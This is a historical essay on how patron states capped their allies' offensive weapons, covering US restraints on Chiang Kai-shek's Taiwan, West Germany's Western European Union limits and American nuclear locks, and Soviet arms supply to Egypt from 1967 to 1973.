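In February 1953 President Eisenhower announced that the US Navy would no longer shield mainland China from Nationalist attack, which newspapers called "unleashing" Chiang. Two months later the United States was about to deliver F-84 jets to Taiwan, and Secretary of State Dulles wanted a quick commitment that Chiang would not use them recklessly. Washington asked the Nationalists to consult it before any operation that would radically change the pattern or tempo of the fighting, including any offensive use of aircraft. They readily agreed, according to Henry (2022) in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*.

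Chiang also wanted a defence treaty. In May 1954 Dulles told Chiang's ambassador that the United States would not take on treaty obligations that might bring it directly into the fighting. Chiang had until then promised only to consult the United States before any important military action, but in July he offered to seek its agreement. When Communist guns shelled Quemoy that September, his forces waited four days for American approval before retaliating.

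By then American officers were also supervising small operations. Messages from the same month in the files of the U.S. State Department (1954) show that a raid by more than a company outside the area around the port of Amoy needed the agreement of the American commander in the Pacific.

### The notes of 10 December 1954

The two governments signed a mutual defence treaty on 2 December 1954. It covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores but left unclear whether the United States would defend the islands off the mainland coast. Eight days later Dulles and George Yeh, Chiang's foreign minister, exchanged notes on how the treaty would work. The notes, which appear in the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Defense Treaty with the Republic of China* (1955), contain two restrictions.

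Under the promise to consult, any use of force from territory that Chiang's government controlled would be "a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was clearly self-defence. This is use control by consent. It applied to the offshore islands as well as to Taiwan, so Chiang could not avoid it by attacking from Quemoy.

The second restriction barred either country from moving forces that the two had built up together off Taiwan and the Pescadores without the other's agreement, if the move would substantially weaken the defence of those islands. Without it, Chiang could have sent his best divisions to the offshore islands and left the Americans to fill the gap on Taiwan.

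Dulles (1954), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, told Eisenhower that the arrangement would not let the Nationalists involve the United States in a war with Communist China. His summary overstated the restrictions in the notes. It left out the exception for emergencies. It also described the second restriction as a ban on sending equipment to the offshore islands without American agreement, though the text forbids only transfers large enough to weaken Taiwan substantially. By 1958 Chiang had about a third of his ground forces on the offshore islands.

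On paper the restrictions bound both governments. Dulles (1954), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*, thought Taiwan should therefore welcome publication of the notes. Yeh disagreed. He had warned that a public protocol would show the world Free China on an American leash, and Dulles agreed to exchange the notes in secret while reserving the right to release them. The secrecy lasted less than a month, because Eisenhower sent the notes to the Senate with the treaty on 6 January 1955.

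Chiang went further in October 1958, after a second crisis over Quemoy. The Harvard Crimson's *Dulles, Chiang Agree Not to Use* (1958) reported a joint communiqué in which his government publicly renounced force as its means of returning to the mainland.

### Too few ships and aircraft

Chiang tested the arrangement hardest in 1962. Mao's Great Leap Forward had brought famine to the mainland, and Chiang believed people there would revolt if his soldiers appeared. He asked for five C-130 transport aircraft to drop five teams of 200 men in southern China.

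President Kennedy's advisers thought the plan hopeless but feared that a flat refusal might provoke Chiang into acting alone. Kennedy (1962), in *Draft Message From President Kennedy to the Assistant Secretary of State*, told his envoy to repeat that the 1954 notes governed all talk of a return to the mainland. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum to the Chief of the Central Intelligence Agency Station in Taipei* (1962) sets out a counter-offer, under which the United States would prepare two C-123s, a smaller type, and train Chinese crews to fly them. The preparation and training would both take place in the United States and last about six months. Taiwan would receive the aircraft only if the two governments agreed that an operation was feasible and timely.

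Chiang accepted. According to the CIA's *Report of Dr. Cline's Meeting with President Chiang Kai-shek* (1962), he promised to avoid rash action but said he feared that long frustration might lead his junior officers to revolt. An ally may say this to get more from its partner, but it was also a real difficulty for a government that justified itself by promising to return to the mainland.

In May his officials presented a plan for a full invasion. The CIA's *GRC Plan for Military Operations Against Mainland China* (1962; "GRC" is Chiang's government) describes a landing by one marine division, followed by two or three regular divisions and then six to nine more as reinforcements. Taiwan had 68 landing craft, enough to carry only one reinforced division, so its officials asked for naval vessels totalling 100,000 tons. They also asked for 16 B-57 bombers to strike airfields deeper inland, and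 wanted the United States to defend Taiwan during the invasion and replace every lost weapon immediately.

In *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Harriman)* (1962), Harriman instructed the American ambassador, Alan Kirk, to refuse the ships and bombers "under present circumstances" without making the refusal final. He also wanted no more than two C-123s on Taiwan, because more might encourage hopes for the 200-man drops.

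By 1962 American officials were holding up an export licence for 200 rubber assault boats. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China* (1962), Ambassador Kirk reported that Taiwan's defence minister took the delay as an insult, because his government had already promised not to attack without American agreement. Kirk recommended granting the licence, since the boats would add little to Taiwan's ability to attack and Taiwan could buy them in Japan anyway. Washington could enforce a limit on bombers and large landing ships because Taiwan had no other obvious supplier, but a limit on rubber boats could only cause annoyance.

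### The promise, the ships or the odds?

Chiang never invaded the mainland, but his promise alone does not explain this. American officials complained in 1962 that he remembered his duty to consult them but forgot that he also had to obtain their agreement. They took seriously the chance that he would invade without it.

The lack of ships mattered more, because Chiang had landing craft for only one division and would have had to land his army in stages. In June 1962 China moved about seven more divisions into the province opposite Taiwan, apparently because it expected him to attack.

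But even the ships he asked for would probably not have been enough, because his plan depended on a popular uprising and American intelligence saw no sign of one that could threaten the government. From October 1962 Taiwan sent 20-man teams to the mainland, and the Chinese army destroyed every one. When Chiang's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, visited Washington in September 1963, he disclaimed any large attack and asked for transport and technical help with raids, according to the U.S. State Department's *Draft Minutes* (1963). He had also passed on a promise that Taiwan would not invade for 18 months unless the mainland rebelled. The CIA's *Notes for Mr. McCone* (1963) record that he went home understanding that the United States would not support an abrupt military move.

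So the poor odds of success probably did most to keep Chiang from invading, and the shortage of ships made them worse. They would have mattered less if he had expected the United States to rescue a failing invasion, as Rhee had hoped it would in Korea. The notes and the repeated American refusals gave Chiang good reason to doubt that it would.

Taiwan's signed promise also gave Washington something to cite when reassuring China, which the shortage of ships did not. On 23 June 1962, with Chinese troops massing on the coast, an American diplomat in Warsaw told China's ambassador that the United States had no intention of supporting an attack by Taiwan in existing circumstances, and that Taiwan was obliged not to attack without American consent.

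### Did Washington impose the leash?

Cha argues that the United States chose separate alliances in Asia partly to control rulers like Chiang. Henry disputes that Washington planned this. He argues that the United States wanted to avoid new alliances in 1949 and early 1950, then built them one at a time. In his account, it needed bases in Japan, its wartime allies wanted protection from a rearmed Japan, and each government compared its own treaty with its neighbours'.

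Chiang plays a more active part in this account. He watched the United States withhold a treaty from Rhee until Rhee accepted limits, and concluded that he would have to accept limits too. In June 1953 Dulles, who thought Chiang was encouraging Rhee's defiance, hinted that American support for Taiwan might also be at risk. This hurt Chiang, who had in fact urged Rhee to settle. A year later he offered the United States a veto over his own army in exchange for a treaty. Britain and New Zealand also wanted Chiang restrained. They questioned Dulles closely about the treaty, and he reassured them by describing Chiang's promises.

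Henry's evidence on the sequence of events is strong and weakens the idea of a master plan, but it does less to weaken Cha's account of control through dependence. Chiang volunteered restraint because he needed something only the United States could give, which Dulles had refused while the risk of war remained. American officials had also asked for the first promise, over the F-84s, before Chiang made his larger offer.

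### "Arms of a defensive character"

The United States recognised the government in Beijing on 1 January 1979 and ended the defence treaty a year later. The promise in the 1954 notes rested on the treaty's obligations, so it lost its basis when the treaty ended. The United States kept supplying weapons, and Yarhi-Milo and colleagues give Taiwan as an example of arms supplies outlasting an alliance.

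Congress set the new terms in the Taiwan Relations Act of April 1979. One clause caps the kind of weapon, making it American policy to provide Taiwan with "arms of a defensive character". Another sets a self-defence floor on the amount, saying that the United States will supply what Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". The Act defines neither the cap nor the floor, and it does not promise that the United States will fight.

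In August 1982 the United States also publicly promised China that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed the level of recent years, in quality or quantity, and would gradually fall. In a private memorandum signed at the time, President Reagan made that reduction conditional on China's peaceful conduct and tied the supply of arms to the threat Taiwan faced, in effect keeping the right to raise the cap.

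No official list divides defensive weapons from offensive ones. Taiwan makes a request, the State and Defense Departments review it, and the president notifies Congress of any large sale, which Congress can vote to block. The Taiwan Relations Act requires the president and Congress to rely solely on their judgement of Taiwan's needs. A weapon therefore counts as defensive when American officials decide that Taiwan needs it for defence, and their decisions have changed with the threat. Reagan refused Taiwan an advanced fighter in 1982, but President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16s in 1992.

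Submarines, which can sink an invasion fleet or blockade a mainland port, have long been disputed. Washington refused for years to sell them to Taiwan because it considered them offensive, then approved the sale of eight diesel submarines in 2001. American shipyards no longer built that type, and no sale followed. Taiwan eventually built its own with foreign parts and advice, including American technology. It launched the first, the *Hai Kun*, in 2023 and began sea trials in 2025.

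### The bomb and the missiles

The United States never judged Taiwan's nuclear work case by case. Taiwan began a secret weapons effort after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium and started to build a laboratory that could extract the plutonium from used fuel. International inspections raised suspicions, and in 1976 Chiang Ching-kuo, by then premier, promised the United States that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. American officials then made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory.

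Work resumed quietly in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear institute, was reporting to the CIA, which brought him to the United States in January 1988. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, died within days. The Americans pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme, and Taiwan shut the reactor for good.

Taiwan had much to lose by refusing. It relied on the United States for weapons, whatever protection it could expect, and cooperation on the nuclear power stations that by the mid-1980s produced about half its electricity. Even so, Taiwan was breaking its 1976 promise, and the United States needed an informant inside the institute to find out.

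American pressure on missiles achieved less. In the early 1980s Taiwan shelved Sky Horse, a ballistic missile with a range of several hundred kilometres, after the United States objected. It later developed the Hsiung Feng IIE, a cruise missile with a range of at least 600 kilometres. In 2007 an official of George W. Bush's National Security Council said that offensive weapons on either side of the strait were destabilising. Taiwan kept working on the missile, and in 2021 its defence minister confirmed that the island was mass-producing a long-range missile and developing three more.

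A missile programme is harder to stop than a plutonium programme because it has no single reactor to close, and Taiwan's engineers could make much of what they needed. The United States also had less reason to stop it. China's forces had grown so much that a few hundred missiles could not make a war of conquest attractive to Taiwan, but they could damage the ports and airfields from which China would launch an invasion. The remaining danger was that Taiwan might fire early in a crisis and widen it.

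By 2025 the United States was selling Taiwan weapons that could reach the mainland. In December the administration notified Congress of proposed sales worth about $11 billion, including 82 mobile rocket launchers and 420 ATACMS, ballistic missiles with a range of about 300 kilometres. Three months earlier Taiwan's state weapons institute had shown a version of the Barracuda-500, a cheap cruise missile that it planned to build on the island with the American company Anduril. Anduril says the original has a range of more than 900 kilometres, compared with 600 for the missile that had worried American officials in 2007. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, proposed an extra defence budget of about $40 billion for 2026 to 2033 to pay for such purchases. By then slow deliveries often limited Taiwan more than American restrictions on what it could buy, since it was still waiting for roughly $20 billion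 of weapons from earlier sales.

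## West Germany from 1954: limits by treaty, and American warheads under lock

West Germany's limits were set out in an official list, which Taiwan's have never had. The list even gave the maximum length and diameter of the anti-aircraft missiles that German factories could make. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted it in October 1954, nine years after Germany's defeat. In return, the Western powers ended their occupation of West Germany and admitted it to NATO.

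North Korea's attack in 1950 convinced American planners that they needed German divisions to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet army. France, which German armies had invaded three times since 1870, would accept those divisions only under tight control. The governments first tried to merge their forces in a European Defence Community, but the French parliament rejected it in August 1954. Within weeks they agreed instead to enlarge the Brussels Treaty, a 1948 alliance of Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Its preamble still mentioned steps to take if Germany returned to "a policy of aggression". The negotiators replaced those words with a phrase about European unity, let in West Germany and Italy, and named the new body the Western European Union (WEU).

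The United States did not join the WEU, so it shared the patron's role with West Germany's neighbours. They voted on the limits, while the United States supplied most of the protection and an American general commanded NATO's forces in Europe.

### What West Germany gave up

The limits appear in the UK Government's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955). Adenauer undertook that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and the protocols contain no procedure for lifting that ban. He also gave up making a second group of weapons:

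- guided and long-range missiles, except small anti-aircraft missiles with a range of up to 32 kilometres
- influence mines, which explode when they sense a passing ship
- warships of more than 3,000 tons and submarines of more than 350 tons
- bombers for strategic purposes.

The WEU's council could shorten this second list by a two-thirds vote if NATO's supreme commander in Europe recommended the change on military grounds and the West German government requested it.

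A separate protocol capped the forces that each continental member would place under NATO command in peacetime. West Germany's ceiling was 12 divisions, about 1,350 aircraft, and light vessels for coastal defence and escort. Raising it required every member's consent.

Twelve divisions could not have reunited Germany by force against the Soviet army stationed in the East, and Adenauer had promised in London that October never to try. In the earlier model's terms, the attack threshold for a conventional war was far above the cap. The cap mattered more for reassuring the neighbours, and for years West Germany's forces were below it anyway. According to CVCE's *Armaments control*, a history of the WEU's inspections, West Germany took until the end of 1963 to raise its 12 divisions, much longer than anyone had expected.

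The ban on nuclear weapons covered only manufacture on German territory, so West Germany could still own such weapons or help to make them elsewhere. In 1957 its defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, signed secret agreements with France, and then with France and Italy, to develop arms together, including in the nuclear field. The WEU learned of the three-way agreement only afterwards. Charles de Gaulle, rather than the treaty or its inspectors, closed this way around the ban when he returned to power in France in 1958 and ended the nuclear part of the cooperation.

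Adenauer also doubted that the promise was permanent. He later recalled that Dulles had told him it would hold only while circumstances stayed the same.

### Fifty people in Paris

The WEU created an Agency for the Control of Armaments to check these promises. The agency had to verify that West Germany built none of the forbidden weapons and that no member kept more heavy weapons on the European mainland than its forces required. Because it counted every member's weapons, its inspectors visited French and Belgian depots as well as German ones, which made the inspections easier for Bonn to accept.

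*Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (1971), by the WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments, describes the agency's routine. Each year the member governments answered questionnaires about their stocks, production, imports and defence budgets. The staff compared the answers with NATO's annual review, American and Canadian records of military aid, and the specialist press. Teams of about three experts then visited depots and factories, where they checked the account books and counted the weapons, or a sample of them. Checking a ban was less straightforward, because the experts had to look for signs of a banned production line.

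About 50 people did this work, some 20 of them experts. In 15 years they carried out around 850 inspections, a little over one a week across all the continental members. The protocols provided for free access on demand and checks at irregular intervals, but the agency always notified governments before each inspection.

It also had several blind spots:

- **Britain.** The agency could work only on the mainland. Britain also kept inspectors out of its depots there by calling them NATO facilities.
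- **French nuclear sites.** France refused to admit inspectors, on the ground that deterrence was a matter of national sovereignty.
- **Forces under NATO command.** NATO inspected these itself and passed on the results. They included almost all of West Germany's combat units.
- **Police and internal defence forces.** A speaker in the British parliament complained in Hansard (1959) that the agency had orders to accept whatever numbers each government declared.
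- **Private arms factories.** A convention to govern these inspections needed every member's ratification. France and Italy had not ratified it by March 1963, as Hansard (1963) records, and it was still not in force in 1971.

The agency's most serious weakness was that it lacked experts to check the most important ban, the one on nuclear weapons. In December 1962, a British minister was asked whether its staff now included experts in nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, and answered "No" (Hansard, *Western European Union armaments control*).

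So the agency alone would probably not have caught a determined cheat, but West Germany's partners had better ways of finding out. More than 200,000 American soldiers lived in the country, alongside British and French forces, and German officers served on NATO's staffs. German newspapers and opposition politicians could also expose a secret programme. A plant for making bomb material would have been hard to hide from all of them.

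In CVCE's judgement, the inspections helped restore trust between France and West Germany. Most of the disputes inside the agency were between France and Britain. As part of the 1954 bargain, Britain had promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent, but in 1957 it decided to cut them. France, which had at first worried about too many German soldiers, then asked the agency to watch for members falling below their minimum levels as carefully as for members exceeding their maximum.

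### How the list of forbidden weapons shrank

British ministers reported most of the changes to parliament (Hansard 1961, 1963, 1980). The last entry in the table comes from a motion by Reents, a Green member of the West German parliament, *Nichtaufhebung der WEU-Rüstungsbeschränkungen* (1984).

| Date | What West Germany could now build |
|---|---|
| 9 May 1958 | Guided anti-tank missiles |
| 16 October 1958 | One training ship of up to 5,000 tons |
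| 21 October 1959 | Surface-to-air and air-to-air missiles for air defence |
| 24 May 1961 | Influence mines, eight destroyers of up to 6,000 tons with tactical missiles, and naval supply ships of the same size |
| 9 October 1963 | Six submarines of up to 1,000 tons, with a limit of 450 tons on the rest |
| 21 July 1980 | Warships of any kind |
| 27 June 1984 | Long-range missiles and strategic bombers |

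The first missiles under discussion were anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons, which came close to what Jervis would have called defensive. The larger ships followed as NATO gave the German navy more tasks.

This procedure dealt with the problem that had made the American cap on South Korea fail, which was that Washington did not raise it as the threat grew. In West Germany, the officer who recommended changes would also have to defend the country, so he had every reason to notice when the cap fell below the self-defence floor. Under the two-thirds rule, no single neighbour could block him.

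The drawback was that the changes only loosened the limits, and not always purely for military reasons. By 1971 West Germany planned to build four submarines for Greece under its allowance of six. The British government told parliament that the council had taken note of the plan and that nobody had asked the council to act (Hansard, 1971).

On 15 June 1984 the West German government asked for an end to the last limits on its conventional weapons. The council agreed 12 days later, on the eve of a planned debate in the Bundestag, the West German parliament. Reents and his fellow Greens objected that the limits were a useful signal of restraint to neighbours, and that the government might want to build and export the weapons. Reddemann, Gansel and Horacek (1985), in *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses*, record that the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats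 on the foreign affairs committee all voted against the Greens' main motion to restore the limits.

In October 1984 the WEU's ministers decided that most of the agency's work was no longer needed. They agreed to stop counting conventional weapons by 1 January 1986 but to keep the commitments and controls on atomic, biological and chemical weapons (Western European Union, *Document on institutional reform of WEU*, 1984).

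### German aircraft, American warheads

None of these changes gave West Germany nuclear weapons, yet its defence seemed to require them. NATO did not expect conventional forces to stop a full Soviet offensive, so it planned to use nuclear weapons early. German units without them would have held part of the front with weaker arms than the allied units beside them. But a West German government with its own bombs might start a nuclear war, or threaten to start one to force the Americans to act.

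Under a NATO arrangement that began in the late 1950s, West Germany bought aircraft and missiles that could deliver nuclear warheads and trained crews for them. The United States kept the warheads in Germany under American guard. This did not break the 1954 ban, which covered only manufacture.

People called this a two-key system. Some missiles did need two officers with two keys, but the phrase usually meant that both governments had to act, so either could refuse. The American president had to release the warhead, and German crews had to fly the aircraft or fire the missile.

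In practice, American control of the warheads was weaker than it sounded. To survive a surprise attack, some allied fighter-bombers stood ready to take off within minutes, with American bombs already attached and a few American guards beside them. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of those bombs, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints a collection from the National Security Archive. Another concern was that front-line commanders might fire on their own initiative if a stronger army was about to overrun them. One American official complained that papers on the subject gave the impression that field units would use their weapons as they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

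President Kennedy asked for stronger controls in August 1961, as the Berlin crisis grew worse. On 6 June 1962 he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, published as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It committed the United States to buying "permissive links" for every nuclear weapon in NATO's commands, whether American or allied forces were to use it. A permissive link is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off the weapon in the normal way. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work among the government's most urgent projects.

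With the locks, control of the warheads no longer depended only on the guards, a weakness Rhee had exploited in 1953 when the prison guards obeyed him instead of the allied command. American sentries in Germany were unlikely to obey a German chancellor, but a German unit could have overpowered a handful of them in the confusion of a battle. The lock would have prevented that unit from using a bomb it captured. The United States also fitted locks to its own units' weapons, which made the policy less insulting to the allies and guarded against an American officer acting alone.

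The locks did not ease West German fears of abandonment, and they made the country's dependence on the American president plainer. Bonn could keep its own aircraft on the ground, but it could not make the president release a warhead, and it had no veto over American weapons that might explode on German soil. Washington spent several years promoting a fleet of missile ships with crews from several allied countries, which would have given West Germany a larger share in nuclear forces, but the plan collapsed in the mid-1960s. In 1966 NATO instead set up a Nuclear Planning Group, in which West German ministers helped to write the rules for using nuclear weapons, though the president still decided whether to release the warheads.

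### Did Washington force Bonn to do without the bomb?

Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that West Germany stopped seeking nuclear weapons because the United States threatened to abandon it militarily if it continued. In his account, West German leaders doubted that American nuclear protection would last, and they tried to get their own weapons between 1954 and 1969. Scholars have usually credited West Germany's restraint to that protection, reasoning that an ally who can rely on it does not need a bomb.

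In Gerzhoy's account, for such a threat to work, the ally must depend on the patron's forces and believe that the patron will stay if the ally complies. As noted earlier, a threat to withdraw protection can make the ally want the forbidden weapon more. The second condition addresses this problem, because an ally that can rely on the patron to stay can avoid losing protection by complying.

American threats to withdraw troops were believable because many in Washington wanted to bring them home. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes how successive administrations in the first decade of the Cold War tried to build up France and West Germany so that American troops could leave. In January 1963 Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship with de Gaulle, who wanted a Europe less dependent on the United States. American officials responded by warning about the future of their troops, and the Bundestag added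 a preamble to the treaty that reaffirmed West Germany's ties to NATO.

The same evidence also counts against Gerzhoy's argument. If the Americans wanted to leave anyway, West German leaders had less reason to believe that good behaviour would make them stay. An ally that expects to lose its protector has a strong motive to build a bomb while it still can. Gerzhoy's argument therefore depends on what American officials promised in private and whether Bonn believed them. Schneider and Gerzhoy (2016) continued the debate in *The United States and West Germany's Quest for Nuclear Weapons*.

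One rival explanation is domestic opinion. An editors' note to the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) in German History in Documents and Images calls the renunciation voluntary and not especially difficult, because Germans were already debating what nuclear war would mean for them. As they learned more about NATO's plans, many came to see that their own country would be the battlefield and that hundreds of thousands would die. Another explanation is that West German leaders who hoped for better relations with the East knew the Soviet Union would not tolerate a German bomb.

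The date West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favours these rival accounts. It signed on 28 November 1969, five weeks after Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat who wanted an understanding with Moscow, became chancellor. The previous government had faced the same American pressure and had not signed. Gerzhoy's account is stronger for earlier years, when Adenauer and Strauss wanted to keep the nuclear option open and had to be careful how far they pursued it. American threats may have held West Germany back until it had a government that did not want the bomb.

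### Why the limits lasted

Germany's renunciation of atomic, biological and chemical weapons has outlived all the other limits of 1954, and even those lasted for up to 30 years without any known serious breach. Allied troops were probably the main reason the limits held. With them there, West Germany could count on more help in a war, so it could be safe without certain weapons. The troops also made secret work on those weapons riskier, and the Americans could threaten to withdraw theirs.

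The promise of help also took a form that gives a patron room to cap an ally's offensive weapons, because it was firm but covered only victims of attack. In the Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954), the members undertook to give any member attacked in Europe all the military and other aid in their power. That pledge is firmer than NATO's, which lets each member decide what action is necessary.

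Agreement among several states made the limits harder to undo. Washington could ration Rhee's ammunition one year and relax the rationing the next, whereas West Germany's limits could change only through a vote. The other members had also accepted ceilings and inspectors, and Britain had pledged its troops. No member could leave the treaty for 50 years. A West German government that broke its word would have offended six allies at once, including its main trading partners, while it was trying to show that Germany had changed.

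Adenauer got sovereignty and an alliance in return for accepting the limits, so German consent was more than a formality, even though an occupied country had little choice in 1954. His successors could lawfully ask for more weapons, and usually got them. They therefore had less to gain from cheating than a government whose requests were always refused.

West Germany was also an easier case than South Korea or Taiwan, because its leaders wanted reunification but had no plan to fight for it. The limits on ships and missiles never had to stop a government determined to attack, so the fact that they lasted is little evidence of how well they would have restrained a leader like Rhee. The nuclear limit was harder to maintain because some German leaders did want the weapon, so the United States relied on guards, locks and pressure as well as a promise.

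### The renunciation in 2026

The 1954 protocols no longer bind Germany. The WEU's members decided in 2010 to wind it up, and France's withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2011, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol No.III on the Control of Armaments*.

By then Germany had made the promise again in stronger terms. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty it may not acquire nuclear weapons from anyone, which closes the gap that Strauss had tried to use. In the Two Plus Four Treaty of 1990, which cleared the way for reunification, the two German states renounced making, possessing or controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They also agreed to limit the united country's armed forces to 370,000 people, well above the current number. A party can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, but the 1990 treaty has no exit clause.

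Doubts about American protection have reopened the debate over German nuclear weapons but have not so far changed the policy. Fakti's *Germany to acquire nuclear weapons* reports that in February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he did not want Germany to consider its own nuclear arsenal, and cited both treaties. He could, however, imagine German aircraft carrying French or British bombs. German Tornados at Büchel air base already stand ready to carry some of the roughly 100 American bombs that the United States still keeps in Europe.

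Merz and President Emmanuel Macron met that July, partly at Nörvenich air base, and reached a deal on nuclear cooperation, according to the South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences* (2026). Germany also plans to have Europe's strongest conventional forces by 2039. Macron has long said that only a French president can decide to use French nuclear weapons. If German pilots ever carried them, Germany would need French approval to use them, just as it has needed American approval to use American warheads since the 1950s.

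## Egypt and the Soviet Union, 1967 to 1973: a war planned around the missing weapons

In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a morning, then took the Sinai peninsula as far as the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union, Egypt's patron, replaced almost 80 per cent of the lost aircraft, tanks and artillery within six months and sent more than 5,000 advisers, according to *The Russians Are Going* (Daigle 2004).

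Egypt openly meant to recover Sinai, by force if diplomacy failed, whereas West Germany's leaders had no plan to fight for reunification. Soviet leaders also wanted Israel out of Sinai, but by negotiation. They gave Egypt extensive air defences, but for years refused or delayed the aircraft and missiles that could strike deep into Israel. No treaty set out this limit, and historians still argue over how far Soviet leaders intended it.

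### Fighters in place of bombers

President Gamal Abdel Nasser complained in Moscow in July 1968 that Israel's Mirages had a radius of action of 550 kilometres and his own MiG-21s only 250, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of the Discussions between Cdes. L.I. Brezhnev, A.N. Kosygin, N.V. Podgorny* (1968). He wanted aircraft that could hit any point in Israel. He also promised, much as Chiang Kai-shek had promised Washington, that Egypt would not start fighting without Soviet agreement.

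Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted Egypt to have a "powerful defensive army" first and an offensive one later. Alexei Kosygin, the premier, proposed to send MiG-21 fighters in place of some of the Il-28 bombers that Moscow had promised. He also offered portable anti-aircraft missiles and small anti-tank rockets, both so new that no other country had received them. Nasser had proposed a mutual defence treaty, but Brezhnev put it off because Soviet help under a treaty might lead to a larger war in a future conflict.

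A year later Brezhnev told Ali Sabri, a senior Egyptian politician, that the Arabs had enough weapons and needed to learn to use them. He also warned that Egypt's skirmishing along the canal must not give Israel a pretext for a large clash (*Record of a Conversation between L. I. Brezhnev and Ali Sabri*, Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1969).

In January 1970 Israeli aircraft began bombing Egypt's heartland. Nasser flew secretly to Moscow, and from March Soviet crews manned Egyptian missile sites and Soviet pilots flew some of Egypt's fighters. Gawrych recounts in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that Israeli pilots shot down four of these Soviet-flown fighters on 30 July. Soviet fear of a wider war thus had a concrete basis by the time a ceasefire began in August. Within minutes, Egypt was breaking the terms by moving anti-aircraft missiles up to the canal. By the spring of 1971, the American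 secretary of state, William Rogers, thought Egypt had the strongest missile defences outside the Soviet Union.

### Deliveries that Brezhnev stopped

Nasser died in September 1970, and his successor, Anwar Sadat, kept asking for offensive weapons. *Soviet Military Assistance to Egypt During Early Presidency of Anwar Sadat* (Kuzmin and Abdalla, 2024) reconstructs the bargaining from Russian archives and Egyptian memoirs. In December 1970 Brezhnev approved arms worth 636 million roubles, mostly for air defence. The Soviets advised the Egyptians not to fight without a plan that was 200 per cent certain to succeed.

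In March 1971 Sadat asked in person for MiG-25s and for bombers that could launch missiles. Brezhnev agreed on condition that Egypt use them only with Moscow's permission, a form of use control. Sadat rejected the condition, saying that only Egypt's president could command Egyptian aircraft. General Gamasy, later Egypt's chief of operations, recalled in his memoirs that Sadat accused Moscow of keeping him two steps behind Israel when he wanted only equality (quoted in *Al-Sadat ends the services of all Soviet military experts*, yom-kippur-1973.info).

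That October the two governments agreed that the Soviet Union would supply Egypt with ten missile-carrying Tu-16 bombers, 100 MiG-21s and a squadron of MiG-23s, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Sadat said he needed to be able to answer Israeli raids deep inside Egypt and would not strike deep inside Israel first.

The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes of the Discussion Between President Tito and President Sadat* (1972) record Sadat's complaint to the Yugoslav president that February that promised Soviet weapons had not arrived. According to Sadat, Moscow had promised Tu-22 bombers the previous May and never sent them. It had delivered four scout planes, but these had flown only four missions because their Soviet crews would not take off without Moscow's approval. Sadat said Brezhnev had admitted stopping the October deliveries himself, because he wanted nothing to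 happen in the Middle East before President Nixon's visit to Moscow in May.

Détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers, therefore explains the timing well, but Soviet leaders had other reasons for caution. They doubted that Egypt could win, and another defeat would have discredited Soviet weapons and might have pulled in Soviet troops. They also distrusted Sadat. In February 1971, without consulting them, he had offered to reopen the canal in return for a partial Israeli withdrawal, and in May he had purged his pro-Soviet rivals. Rogers suspected that the stalemate suited Moscow because it kept the Arabs angry with the United States.

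Sadat looked for other suppliers. He told Tito that Saudi Arabia had given him 40 British Lightning fighters, and that the Soviets, when they heard, had offered him a licence to build an improved MiG-21. The MiG-21 was an interceptor, but Sadat wanted fighter-bombers to match Israel's American Phantoms, and he hoped to build British-French Jaguars with Libyan money. Kuzmin and Abdalla conclude that his search for another supplier failed.

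### The advisers leave and the weapons arrive

In April 1972 Sadat wrote to Brezhnev, pleading for offensive air power, and the CIA obtained a copy of the letter. Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that Sadat feared the United States and the Soviet Union would agree at their summit to leave the Arab-Israeli situation as it was. The joint statement after the summit did little to reassure him. On 8 July the Soviet ambassador brought Sadat a vague account of the talks that did not mention offensive weapons. Sadat told him that the roughly 10,000 Soviet military advisers and specialists must leave by 17 July.

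The missing weapons may not have been Sadat's only reason for expelling the Soviet troops. Daigle found in American recordings that Sadat had promised Rogers in May 1971 to send most of them home within six months if the United States arranged an interim settlement with Israel. In Daigle's view, Sadat expelled them to show Washington that Egypt was changing sides, and the decision had little to do with preparing for war. In Naumkin's *The 1973 October War and the Soviet Union*, Andrey Baklanov, then an attaché at the Soviet embassy in Cairo, recalls in an interview that Soviet commanders had wanted to reduce their presence well before 1972 but the Politburo had told them to stay. These explanations are compatible, because Sadat could use the same order to punish Moscow, court Washington and remove crews who took instructions from Moscow.

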